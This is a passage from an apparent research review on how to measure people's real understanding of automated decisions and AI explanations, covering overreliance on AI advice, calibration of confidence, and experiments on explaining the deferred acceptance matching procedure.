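The assistant raised scores during practice. On the test, people who had practised with only the assistant scored slightly lower than people without AI, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval included both a substantial loss and a moderate gain, so the experiment does not show that the AI was harmless. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the full answer discouraged people from relying on the assistant. Fewer than 40 per cent of those with only the assistant ever asked for the full answer.

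Feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised their odds of solving a test problem without AI by about half (odds ratio 1.51), but the evidence for this gain is thin. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers' planned one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, gave a p-value of .030. A two-sided test would give about .06. The points had no significant effect on either outcome, and seem mainly to have made people use the assistant less.

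Feedback made people less likely to ask for a full answer again, but it did not stop them from asking in the first place. After asking for a full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time with feedback and 70 per cent without. Feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting their own test scores.

People who received feedback while practising with AI did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss but did not make practising with AI better than practising without it. The test came straight after practice, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later. Learning fractions differs from learning how a lender or a benefits office decides, but an AI mediator could easily give similar feedback. For example, it could tell a claimant that she has asked for the answer in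 each of her last five questions and has not yet tried to apply the rule herself.

### Whether it matters if the AI is always at hand

One student in the website study asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if an AI can build it for you? On this view, it is fairer to test people with the tools they normally have, because they will rarely have to work without AI. For many purposes this is right. Someone who builds a website for fun or needs to fill in a single form may care only about the result. Balepur and colleagues accept that quick results can be enough for personal projects.

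The argument assumes that the AI will be available when people need it. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work as cases where it may not be. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In the invented lender example, let q be the share of occasions on which people can use the mediator. Their average scores would then be:

learned with the mediator: 85q + 45(1 − q) = 45 + 40q

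learned from the guide: 80q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 20q

The two are equal when q = 0.75, so with these numbers, people who learned with the mediator do better overall only if they can use it more than three-quarters of the time. If it is available 95 per cent of the time, they score 83 per cent and the others 79, so the objection would be a good one.

The AI also has to be accurate. If the lender raised its pass mark and the mediator kept using the old one, the 85 per cent that people scored with the mediator's help would no longer apply, and those who had learned least themselves would be least likely to notice the error. A test with the AI present should therefore include some cases that the AI gets wrong, and the examiner should report the scores on those cases separately.

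The objection is weakest when the AI itself needs checking. If a housing office runs the chatbot that explains its decisions, a tenant who can judge a decision only by asking the chatbot has no independent way to find a mistake. She could ask another company's AI, which would help where the two make different mistakes. But when they disagree, she needs some grasp of the rules herself to decide which one to believe.

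Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz with this kind of supervision in mind. They included questions about finding errors because people need that skill to notice when AI-written code is wrong. The people who had learned with the AI fell furthest behind on these questions.

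## Satisfaction, confidence and agreement as measures

Performance tests take effort to build because the examiner needs an answer key, cases on which a wrong rule would fail and, to test retained understanding, a way to remove the AI mediator. It is much easier to ask people whether they understood, or to count how often they followed the system's advice. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) observe in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that researchers often judge explanations by ratings that users give once, with little reason to reflect.

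### What the ratings ask

Researchers usually collect ratings by having people mark statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used a typical set of these statements in an experiment on loan decisions. For perceived understanding, participants rated whether they could see why the system gave the explanations it did, and whether their understanding of its criteria improved over time. For satisfaction, they rated how complete, clear and useful the explanations were and whether they matched expectations. For trust, they rated how competent and predictable the system seemed and how far they trusted it.

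Such ratings can show that an explanation left people confused or annoyed, but a person can also find a false explanation clear and complete. The ratings also partly reflect the person giving them. In the loan experiment, people who said they tend to trust automated systems also rated their understanding of this one higher (a correlation of about .34) and trusted it more (.77).

The wording of the question also matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a thing works while pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Likewise, a claimant who agrees that she understands how housing benefit works may mean only that she knows how to apply.

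### Counting how often people follow the advice

The simplest agreement measure is the share of a person's final decisions that match the system's. If people decide both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can also count how often they switch to it after first disagreeing. Switching is better evidence of influence, because the agreement share also includes decisions people would have made without the advice.

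Two stricter measures separate good advice from bad:

correct reliance on the system = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

correct self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 for correct reliance and 0 for correct self-reliance, while someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse.

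For yes-or-no decisions, a reader can also work out overreliance from just agreement and accuracy. Let s be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that people accept and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. Accepting right advice gives a correct decision, and so does rejecting wrong advice. Agreement (A) and accuracy (P) are therefore:

A = s·r + (1 − s)·w

P = s·r + (1 − s)·(1 − w)

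Subtracting the second line from the first removes r, and rearranging gives:

w = ½ × [1 + (A − P) ÷ (1 − s)]

If agreement equals accuracy, people accept exactly half of the wrong advice. The further agreement rises above accuracy, the more wrong advice they accept.

### Five kinds of help with a loan decision

He and colleagues asked 306 online participants to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. Each person made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people without the AI got about 60 per cent right.

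Everyone saw the recommendations, but the five groups of 61 or 62 people had different help in understanding them:

- One group had no explanation.
- A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as a ranking of the facts that counted most and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation.
- A third group could get the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing from set options.
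- For a fourth group, the chatbot also drew attention to the facts that the person had named as their own reasons.
- The fifth group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

The last column of the table applies the formula above to the published averages, so its figures could be off by about two points.

| Help | Agreement | Accuracy | Correct reliance on the AI | Correct self-reliance | Wrong advice accepted (calculated) |
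|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 87% |
| Chatbot using the person's own reasons | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 93% |

Every kind of explanation significantly raised agreement and lowered correct self-reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059).

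Accuracy hardly changed because a gain and a loss nearly cancelled out. By the same calculation, people without explanations accepted about 76 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice. With the GPT-4 assistant, they accepted about 87 per cent of the right advice and 93 per cent of the wrong advice. Accepting more right advice raised their accuracy by about 8 points, and accepting more wrong advice lowered it by about 7. Counting agreement alone would have shown only that people followed the AI much more often.

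Following the AI's advice every time would have given 70 per cent accuracy in this experiment, more than any group averaged. If the AI had been right only half the time, and people had accepted its right and wrong advice at the same rates as they did here, the group without explanations would have got about 53 per cent right and the assistant group about 47 per cent.

Each person received only three wrong recommendations, so individual scores for self-reliance are very noisy. The researchers added the assistant group later, as a follow-up they had not planned when they registered the study, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those among the original four groups. People with the assistant spent 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations.

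### A claim of better understanding

He and colleagues report in their abstract that a conversational interface can give people a better understanding of the AI than a dashboard, but their results did not support this hypothesis. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots. On the only measure of understanding that did not rely on ratings, the GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations.

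The researchers call that measure objective feature understanding. For each applicant, people named the three facts that had most influenced their own decision. The researchers then compared these with a ranking of the facts by their effect on the AI's recommendation, and gave more credit for facts near the top. The measure therefore compares people's own reasons with the AI's, and people did not have to say what they thought the AI's reasons were.

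A loan officer might know that the AI gives most weight to credit history, but think one old default should not matter and base her decision on income and loan amount. She would get a low score even though she understands the AI. A colleague who copied the top three facts from the display would get full marks without knowing how the AI uses them. The score is closer to a measure of whether people's reasons agree with the AI's than of whether they understand it. Consistent with this, it correlated more strongly with agreement (.47) than any of the ratings did, and it was lower among people with higher correct self-reliance (−.30).

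The assistant group's low score is therefore weak evidence that the assistant harmed people's understanding, although He and colleagues interpret it that way. The group accepted the AI's recommendations as often as any other group, but gave reasons that were less like the AI's. A prediction or counterfactual test would have been more informative and fairly easy to add, because one of the five kinds of explanation already let people change an applicant's details and see the AI's new recommendation. The researchers could have used it to produce the answer key.

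People's ratings of their own understanding were more closely related to agreeing with the AI than to accuracy. Those who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts agreed with the AI more often (.25) and had lower correct self-reliance (−.29), but they were no more accurate (.05). He et al. suggest that the explanations persuaded people that they understood more than they did.

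### The illusion of explanatory depth

This kind of overestimate has a longer history in psychology. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
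2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Rozenblit and Keil used several variations of this procedure and found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people. Power made people more confident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

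Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had seen AI explanations. Forty people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers acted as private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the default risk and shading that showed how much each fact had raised or lowered it. Participants without a technical background thought they understood the AI less well after the researchers had examined their understanding.

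Two of the causes that Chromik and colleagues discuss apply well to public institutions. First, people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. The AI in the experiment combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others, but the shading gave each fact a single value. Second, people have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain. It is much harder to notice a gap in an account of how a benefits office decides than to notice that one cannot name a capital city.

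Easy access to outside help may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count something as their own knowledge because they could quickly get it from a search engine or an AI. A tenant with an AI mediator on her phone might therefore report that she understands the housing rules when she only finds it easy to ask about them.

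A lower rating after a test is evidence that the earlier rating was unreliable. But the lower rating is also a self-report, and a very hard test could push it too low. Researchers who can collect only ratings could improve them with little extra work by having people write down how the system decides before they rate their understanding.

### Misjudging work done with an AI

People also misjudge how well they do when an AI helps them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to ask ChatGPT at least one question about each problem. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had solved.

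| | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People in an earlier study, without AI | 9.45 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 |
| People with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| People's estimate of their own score with ChatGPT | 16.50 |
| People's estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.74 |

The AI raised performance by about 3.5 problems, and people overestimated their own results by about the same amount. They overestimated ChatGPT by slightly more, so much of the error may come from overrating the AI. Before starting, they expected to solve 15.96 problems. Working through all 20 did not lower this estimate, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

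Participants' confidence in single answers was only a little more useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 people did no better than guessing.

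People who knew more about the technology overestimated themselves more, although the correlation was small (.21), and they did not solve more problems. This matters for studies that treat experience with AI as a safeguard.

The first experiment had no group of its own that worked without AI. People often overestimate themselves even without help, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error the AI caused. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results in a second experiment with 452 people, which added such a group and paid participants for judging their performance accurately. Solving logic puzzles with an AI is a different task from understanding an automated system, but a person who asks a mediator about a lender also has to judge how good the resulting answer is.

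Self-reports of effort can be just as insensitive. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot available. While they read, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they had to press a button in response. Researchers on driver distraction use this task because people respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention.

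The students responded 11.2 per cent more slowly when they had the AI, and were still 6.9 per cent slower in the quiz afterwards, which they took without it. However, their ratings of their own workload (p = .18) and of the task's difficulty (p = .16) did not change significantly. On average, they answered 3.22 of the four quiz questions correctly after reading with AI and 3.23 after reading without it.

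White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. But they had 8,048 reaction times and only one set of ratings for each of the 120 tasks, so they could easily have missed a small change in felt effort. Despite the paper's title, the ratings do not show that the work felt easier.

The equal quiz scores do not settle whether the AI affected understanding either. Students had full marks on about half of the tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear. They could also reread the code during the quiz, although a time limit discouraged this. About a quarter of the students described letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code, and one of them thought they had missed vital information as a result. A harder quiz might have shown whether the others had also missed something.

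### Working out the calibration gap

Combining confidence with a performance test gives a more useful measure than either alone. Suppose an examiner asks two people to predict the invented lender's decisions on the same 20 applicants and to state how likely each answer is to be right. One of them learned about the lender from an AI mediator and the other from a leaflet. Both predict 11 decisions correctly, which is 55 per cent. The mediator user's average confidence is 80 per cent and the leaflet reader's is 60 per cent:

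mediator user: 80 − 55 = 25 points

leaflet reader: 60 − 55 = 5 points

The two users score the same on the prediction test, and the mediator user would score higher on a survey of confidence, but the leaflet reader is better off in practice. Suppose that each user has the same confidence in all their own answers, and acts without checking when at least 75 per cent sure. The mediator user then acts on all 20 predictions, nine of which are wrong, while the leaflet reader checks every one.

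A small gap between average confidence and accuracy does not mean that someone knows which of their answers are wrong. The leaflet reader gave a confidence of 60 per cent for every answer, so those figures don't help find the nine errors. A third person could reach the same average by giving 78 per cent to each of the 11 right answers and 38 per cent to each of the nine wrong ones. That person also has a gap of 5 points, but knows which answers to check. On the measure that Fernandes and colleagues used, the leaflet reader would score 0.5 and this person would score 1.

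The gap between confidence and accuracy can also shrink without users learning anything. A warning about AI errors might cut the mediator user's confidence from 80 to 60 per cent, which would reduce the gap from 25 points to 5 while accuracy stayed at 55 per cent. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside the gap.

An AI mediator's manner alone can widen the gap between people's confidence and their understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. A test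 of retained understanding should therefore also record confidence, because people may stay confident after forgetting the explanation.

Misjudgement can also lead people to rely too little on advice. Koch reviews another experiment, with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice that they should have taken. Such a person would have a large calibration gap and a low agreement score.

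### What self-report is good for

Self-report is easy to collect from many people. A public office can add one question about understanding to a form that thousands already fill in, but it could not easily ask all of them to predict the system's output in 20 cases. Self-report is also the only way to learn how an explanation felt to people, including whether they found it insulting or gave up halfway through.

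Ratings can also predict what people do, though not strongly. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often (.25) and were more likely to switch to its advice (.16). Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more checking. Both the attitudes and the behavior were self-reported, so these links may partly reflect how people like to describe themselves.

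Whether people contest a decision may depend more on how well they think they understand it than on how well they actually do. A refused applicant who thinks she understands the refusal, and finds it reasonable, has little reason to ask for a review, even if she has misunderstood the rule. An office forecasting appeals might therefore learn more from applicants' self-reports than from their scores on a prediction test. This is a conjecture, since He and colleagues measured only whether people accepted the AI's advice. The office could not treat a low number of appeals as evidence that people understood its decisions.

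Under some conditions, people judge themselves fairly well. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, everyone predicted their score on the six test problems that they solved without AI. On average, each of the five groups underestimated its score by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a problem. People were also clearly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On a scale of how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5, those who had practised without AI scored 0.75 and those who had practised with only the assistant scored 0.70. The five groups did not differ significantly on this measure. It requires both right and wrong answers, so these figures cover only the roughly 400 people who had at least one of each.

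Fractions are familiar, and people can often check an answer themselves. The students whose ratings of their website code were fairly informative had also worked on that code. People judging an unfamiliar AI from its explanations had much less information to judge by. Their ratings tracked accuracy in the curve experiment only when the highlighting was fully correct, and did not predict accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

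The design of the explanation may matter too. Koch reports that von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations can improve people's judgement of their own abilities, and attributes this to making it easy to see how a person's reasoning differs from the AI's. An AI mediator could do something similar by asking a claimant to predict the decision on her own case before it explains the rule. A wrong prediction would then show her where her understanding failed.

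## Experiments on a matching system used by schools and hospitals

Deferred acceptance is an automated procedure that assigns applicants to places, such as pupils to schools or new doctors to hospitals. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described it in 1962. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places new doctors in American hospitals, uses a modified version. In 2017, 35,696 applicants submitted lists to the NRMP for 31,757 posts. A growing number of school systems also use the procedure.

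Deferred acceptance has a property that should affect every applicant's choices but is hard to see from the rules alone. Economists have tested whether people can carry out the procedure, whether they know about the property and whether they act on it.

### How the procedure works

Each applicant submits a ranking of the schools, and each school has an order of priority among the applicants. The procedure then repeats two steps:

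1. Every applicant without a place applies to the highest school on their list that has not yet rejected them.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.

When a round produces no rejections, the provisional places become final. Acceptance is "deferred" because no school commits itself before then.

Take three invented applicants and three schools with one place each.

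| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Northgate | Riverside | Hillview |
| Ben | Northgate | Hillview | Riverside |
| Chloe | Riverside | Northgate | Hillview |

| School | Highest priority | Middle priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Chloe | Ben | Amara |
| Riverside | Amara | Chloe | Ben |
| Hillview | Ben | Amara | Chloe |

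The procedure takes four rounds:

1. Amara and Ben apply to Northgate, which keeps Ben and rejects Amara. Chloe applies to Riverside, which keeps her.
2. Amara applies to Riverside, where she has priority over Chloe. Riverside keeps Amara and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to Northgate, where she has priority over Ben. Northgate keeps Chloe and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Hillview, which keeps him.

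Everyone ends up with their second choice. Ben held the place at Northgate for two rounds before he lost it.

### Why a true ranking is never worse

Amara has the lowest priority at Northgate, so she may think that putting it first wastes her best chance. But if the other two lists stay the same, she can't get Northgate with any list. She gets Riverside if she ranks it above Hillview, and Hillview if she doesn't. Moving Northgate down would therefore gain her nothing, and putting Hillview first as a safe choice would lose her the place at Riverside.

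The other applicants' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools Amara could get, and her own list has no effect on this. Here she could get Riverside or Hillview, and the procedure gives her whichever she ranked higher. The same reasoning applies to every applicant and any number of schools, so no applicant can do better than by ranking schools in order of true preference. Economists call such a procedure strategyproof.

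Tactical ranking does help under some other procedures. Under immediate acceptance, each school's decisions are final in every round. Northgate would take Ben and Riverside would take Chloe in the first round, leaving Amara with Hillview. If she had ranked Riverside first, she would have got it. Someone who has learned to be tactical in such a system could easily assume that deferred acceptance works the same way.

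Sun and He (2026), in *Truth-Telling and Information Design in School Choice Problems*, note that students can gain by misreporting their preferences when colleges apply to students. Students who do not know which side applies may therefore misreport even when they would gain nothing.

### Five descriptions of one procedure

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested how well 542 people understood deferred acceptance. The participants were 287 Cornell University students in a laboratory and 255 Americans who took part online during live video sessions. Each person competed with three computerised participants for four prizes, the best worth 90 to 99 pence or cents and the worst less than 10. People could see what each prize was worth to them and everyone's priority for it, but not how the computerised participants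 ranked the prizes.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of five descriptions:

- **Standard steps:** the full procedure, much as real matching schemes explain it.
- **Two-stage steps:** a full procedure that first works out which prizes the person could obtain, without using their ranking, and then gives them the one they ranked highest. It always gives the person the same prize as the standard steps. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, had developed descriptions of this kind.
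- **Short description:** only the principle that the person gets their highest-ranked obtainable prize and that their ranking cannot change which prizes are obtainable.
- **Textbook definition:** the property in everyday words, based on the usual definition in game theory.
- **Almost nothing:** a general statement that the procedure tries to give people prizes they ranked highly.

None of the descriptions advised people how to rank the prizes. Those who received full steps practised carrying them out on screen, while those who received the short description or the textbook definition practised saying what a different ranking would have got them. Everyone then played the same ten paid rounds of deferred acceptance and answered the same 18 questions about the property.

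Thirteen of these were counterfactual questions. One asked people to imagine that they had submitted the ranking B-A-C-D and received prize C, then asked whether they could have got A by submitting A-B-C-D. They could not, because they had ranked A above C and would have received A if it had been obtainable. The other five were true-or-false statements about how to earn the most, such as the false claim that people should consider the priorities when choosing a ranking.

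| Description | People | Average score on the 18 questions | Got at least 17 right | Rounds in which people ranked prizes in true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard steps | 122 | 56% | 5% | 56% |
| Two-stage steps | 102 | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Short description | 104 | 71% | 28% | 59% |
| Textbook definition | 103 | 62% | 6% | 53% |
| Almost nothing | 111 | 54% | 2% | 48% |

### Carrying out the steps without seeing what follows

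People learned the standard steps well. In the last training exercise, they used an on-screen tool to work out an outcome on their own, which took ten applications if they made no mistakes. On the first attempt, 76 per cent got everything right, and 84 per cent did so within two attempts. The exercise is a prediction test in which people have the rules and all the facts of the case.

They still scored only 56 per cent on the property questions, about the same as the 54 per cent for people who knew almost nothing about the procedure. About a quarter of the people who learned the standard steps got a perfect training score, but only 24 per cent of these reached 75 per cent on the property questions.

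The average also doesn't show how wrong people were about what to do. More than half of those who had learned the standard steps got all five true-or-false statements wrong, about the same share as among people told almost nothing. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this. These people must have had a consistent but mistaken idea of how to earn the most, such as that they should adjust their ranking to their priorities. A test that treats a score of zero as a lack of knowledge would not detect such mistaken ideas.

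Gonczarowski and colleagues had expected the two-stage steps to teach the property better than the standard steps, because the property can be derived from the two-stage steps in one sentence. But people taught the two-stage steps scored almost the same as those taught the standard ones, even though the two-stage steps included the principle from the short description. Only 44 per cent of the people taught the two-stage steps completed the final training exercise correctly at the first attempt. The researchers suspect that the extra details made the principle harder to notice.

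The short description raised the average score to 71 per cent, significantly more than any other description. Part of its advantage over the standard steps may come from practice, since its training used questions similar to those in the test. But the textbook group had nearly the same practice questions and scored 9 points lower, so the short description's wording and the feedback based on it seem to have mattered too. Even with the short description, most people scored less than half on the five practical statements.

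An AI mediator could easily explain the system's standard steps to a parent accurately. If the parent then worked through an example correctly, she might seem to understand the system, even to herself, but still put a safe school first and lose a place she wanted more. She would also need to know that her list cannot change which schools are open to her, and she might not think to ask.

### Knowing the property and acting on it

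The ten paid rounds were an intervention test because people had to use the procedure to earn as much as they could. The researchers counted how often people ranked the prizes from most to least valuable. A random ranking would match this order about 4 per cent of the time (1 in 24).

The descriptions changed people's rankings much less than their answers to the 18 questions. People given the short description ranked the prizes in true order in 59 per cent of rounds, compared with 56 per cent for those given the standard steps and 48 per cent for those given almost no information. People who understood the property well, scoring above 75 per cent on the questions, ranked truthfully in 83 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 46 per cent for those who scored below that. Below 75 per cent, a higher score made little difference.

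These two results fit together. About 43 per cent of the people with the short description scored above the threshold, compared with 5 per cent of those told almost nothing, a difference of 38 points. If crossing the threshold raises truthful ranking by 37 points, the expected difference between the groups is:

0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14, or 14 points

The observed difference was 11 points. A description can therefore greatly improve some people's understanding but have a small effect on average behaviour, because most people stay below the threshold. The researchers note their sample was slightly too small to detect most differences of this size.

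People's answers to the counterfactual questions alone would have been a poor guide to how they ranked. Among people who got at least 12 of the 13 counterfactual questions right, those who also got four or five of the practical statements right ranked truthfully in 88 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 per cent for those who got none or one of those statements right. Both groups could say what a different ranking would have got them, but the second group had not worked out what this meant for their own choices. Few people did well on the practical statements without also doing well on the counterfactual questions.

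The link between understanding and behaviour was not part of the researchers' preregistered analysis. More attentive or capable people may do better at both, although the link remained when the researchers controlled for education, cognitive scores and attention. People also played the paid rounds before they answered the questions, so some may have chosen answers that justified what they had just done.

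The most common mistake was to swap the two most valuable prizes. In most rounds this did not change what the person won, because they could not have won the top prize anyway. Similarly, Amara would get Riverside whether she ranked it first or second. People who judge by results have little chance to learn from such mistakes, and an examiner who counted only winnings would miss many of them. Gonczarowski and colleagues avoided this by scoring the ranking itself.

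Some people who understand the property may still choose to rank prizes untruthfully. In *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022) tested a model in which people feel gains and losses relative to what they expected. Such a person might rank a prize lower to avoid the disappointment of missing it. Participants departed from their true order more often when competition was stronger, and their most common departures were the ones the model predicts. An untruthful ranking is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a wrong answer to a question about the property.

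The sugar factory experiments by Berry and Broadbent showed that people can control a system without being able to answer questions about it. In the matching experiments, people could carry out the procedure and often answer counterfactual questions, but still failed to use it well. An examiner who wants to know whether applicants will rank schools sensibly has to test that directly.

### From four prizes to a real institution

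The researchers, not an AI, wrote every description in this experiment, and people could not ask follow-up questions or receive a wrong answer. An AI mediator might do better than the short description by correcting each person's particular mistake, or worse by obscuring the principle with too much detail. Finding out which would require testing a mediator with the same rounds and questions, because the published scores cover only the written descriptions.

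Participants also knew exactly what each of the four prizes was worth to them, whereas a parent has to work out which school she prefers, perhaps from dozens, and may confuse the school she wants with the one she expects to get. The rules stayed the same throughout the experiments, and none of the descriptions was false. A benefits office, by contrast, may change its rules or leave decisions to officials, and there may be no single principle that every claimant can follow.

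The short description also had a larger effect among the Cornell students than among the online participants, and among people with higher scores on a short reasoning test. Gonczarowski and colleagues warn that using the description in real schemes could have unequal effects. This matters because one argument for strategyproof procedures is that they remove the advantage of families who know how to manipulate the system.

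### Applicants who misrank

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot tell whether an applicant's ranking is a mistake, because they do not know which places the applicant really prefers. They can identify only the most obvious mistakes, where no plausible preference could explain the list. In Hungary's college admissions, for example, some students submit lists that needlessly give up a chance of a scholarship, and relatively affluent students do this more often.

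Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by giving real applicants a task in which their preferences were known. They recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their lists to the NRMP and did not yet know the results. The students ranked five invented hospital programmes in a simulated match that used the same algorithm. They received a gift card worth between 7.50 and 50 dollars, depending on which programme admitted them, or 5 dollars if none did. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any list out of order lowered their expected payment.

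Although these students had received training and advice for one of the most important decisions of their careers, 23.3 per cent submitted a list that was out of order or incomplete. Those who did so earned 18.20 dollars on average, compared with 22.80 for the others. Misranking did not cause all of this difference. The researchers had randomly assigned each student an invented test score that affected their chances, and students with low scores both earned less and misranked more.

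The study did not measure mistakes on the students' real lists, but there are signs that these are related to mistakes in the simulation. Among students who admitted misrepresenting their preferences to the NRMP, 33.0 per cent misranked in the simulation, compared with 22.6 per cent of the others. Students who misranked had also submitted shorter lists to the NRMP, whose training materials warn against short lists. *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2018), a separate study of the real match, presents evidence that some students try to gain by misrepresenting their preferences, although this cannot work.

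*Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) surveyed third-year students at one American medical school. Of the 140 who replied, 63 per cent said that how competitive they believed they were would at least moderately influence their rank list. Because the survey recorded intentions at a single school, it cannot show how many students later misranked their choices.

In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's study, 97.3 per cent of students trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly, but this trust had no significant relation to whether they ranked truthfully.

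A correct ranking did not always indicate understanding either. Other things being equal, students who overestimated their own reasoning ability were 8 percentage points more likely to rank the programmes in their true order of preference. Rees-Jones and Skowronek suggest that these students may also have overestimated their chances. Someone who expects to get into their favourite programme has no reason to put another one first, even if they believe that less competitive applicants should rank tactically. An examiner could detect this misunderstanding by asking the same person to rank again as a less competitive applicant.

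Allowing for the other factors, students who had taken advice from the NRMP website were 10 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully, while advice from other students made no significant difference. Because students chose where to look for advice, the website may have attracted careful applicants as well as helping them. The researchers also read students' descriptions of the advice they had received and found that a substantial share of the recommended strategies were misguided.

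## Experiments on AI help with laws, policies and politics

The matching experiments did not involve AI, but in other recent studies people used an AI to understand public or legal material, such as contracts, bills and party programmes. Some of these studies scored people's knowledge against an answer key, while others recorded only what people said they had learned.

### What people ask AI about public matters

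In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) studied 4.30 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025, using language models to classify users' messages. A message counted as political if it concerned government or public power, including benefits, courts, taxes and immigration as well as elections. Political messages appeared in 3.9 per cent of the conversations.

Most of these messages were requests for practical help. Of about 249,000 political messages, 64.7 per cent were requests for information or an explanation, 13.0 per cent for help with writing, and 11.8 per cent for processing a document, such as summarising or translating it. Only 9.4 per cent contained an opinion or argument. In the largest of Zu's three collections, government services accounted for 18.7 per cent of political conversations and elections for 4.8 per cent.

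Explicit requests for help with a public agency or a legal matter had their own category. Together with party work and mobilisation, they made up just over 1 per cent of political messages. This probably understates how often people use AI to deal with public agencies, because a question about how a benefit works could be counted as a request for information instead.

The figures are rough. The conversations came from people who had agreed to release them, used a site for comparing models, or published a link to them, and the political share ranged from 3.3 per cent in one collection to 18.7 per cent in another. In a hand-coded sample, human coders and the language model agreed on the purpose of a message only 64 per cent of the time. Nobody tested the users, so we cannot tell from the conversations whether the explanations worked.

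### Reading a text that an AI has simplified

Rewriting difficult text in plain language is one of the most basic jobs an AI mediator can do. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested this in a large randomised experiment at Google, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. Their system, built from Google's Gemini models, simplifies a text while trying to keep all its information. One model rewrote the text, and others scored the result for readability and for lost, added or distorted claims. The system used these scores to improve its instructions over 824 rounds.

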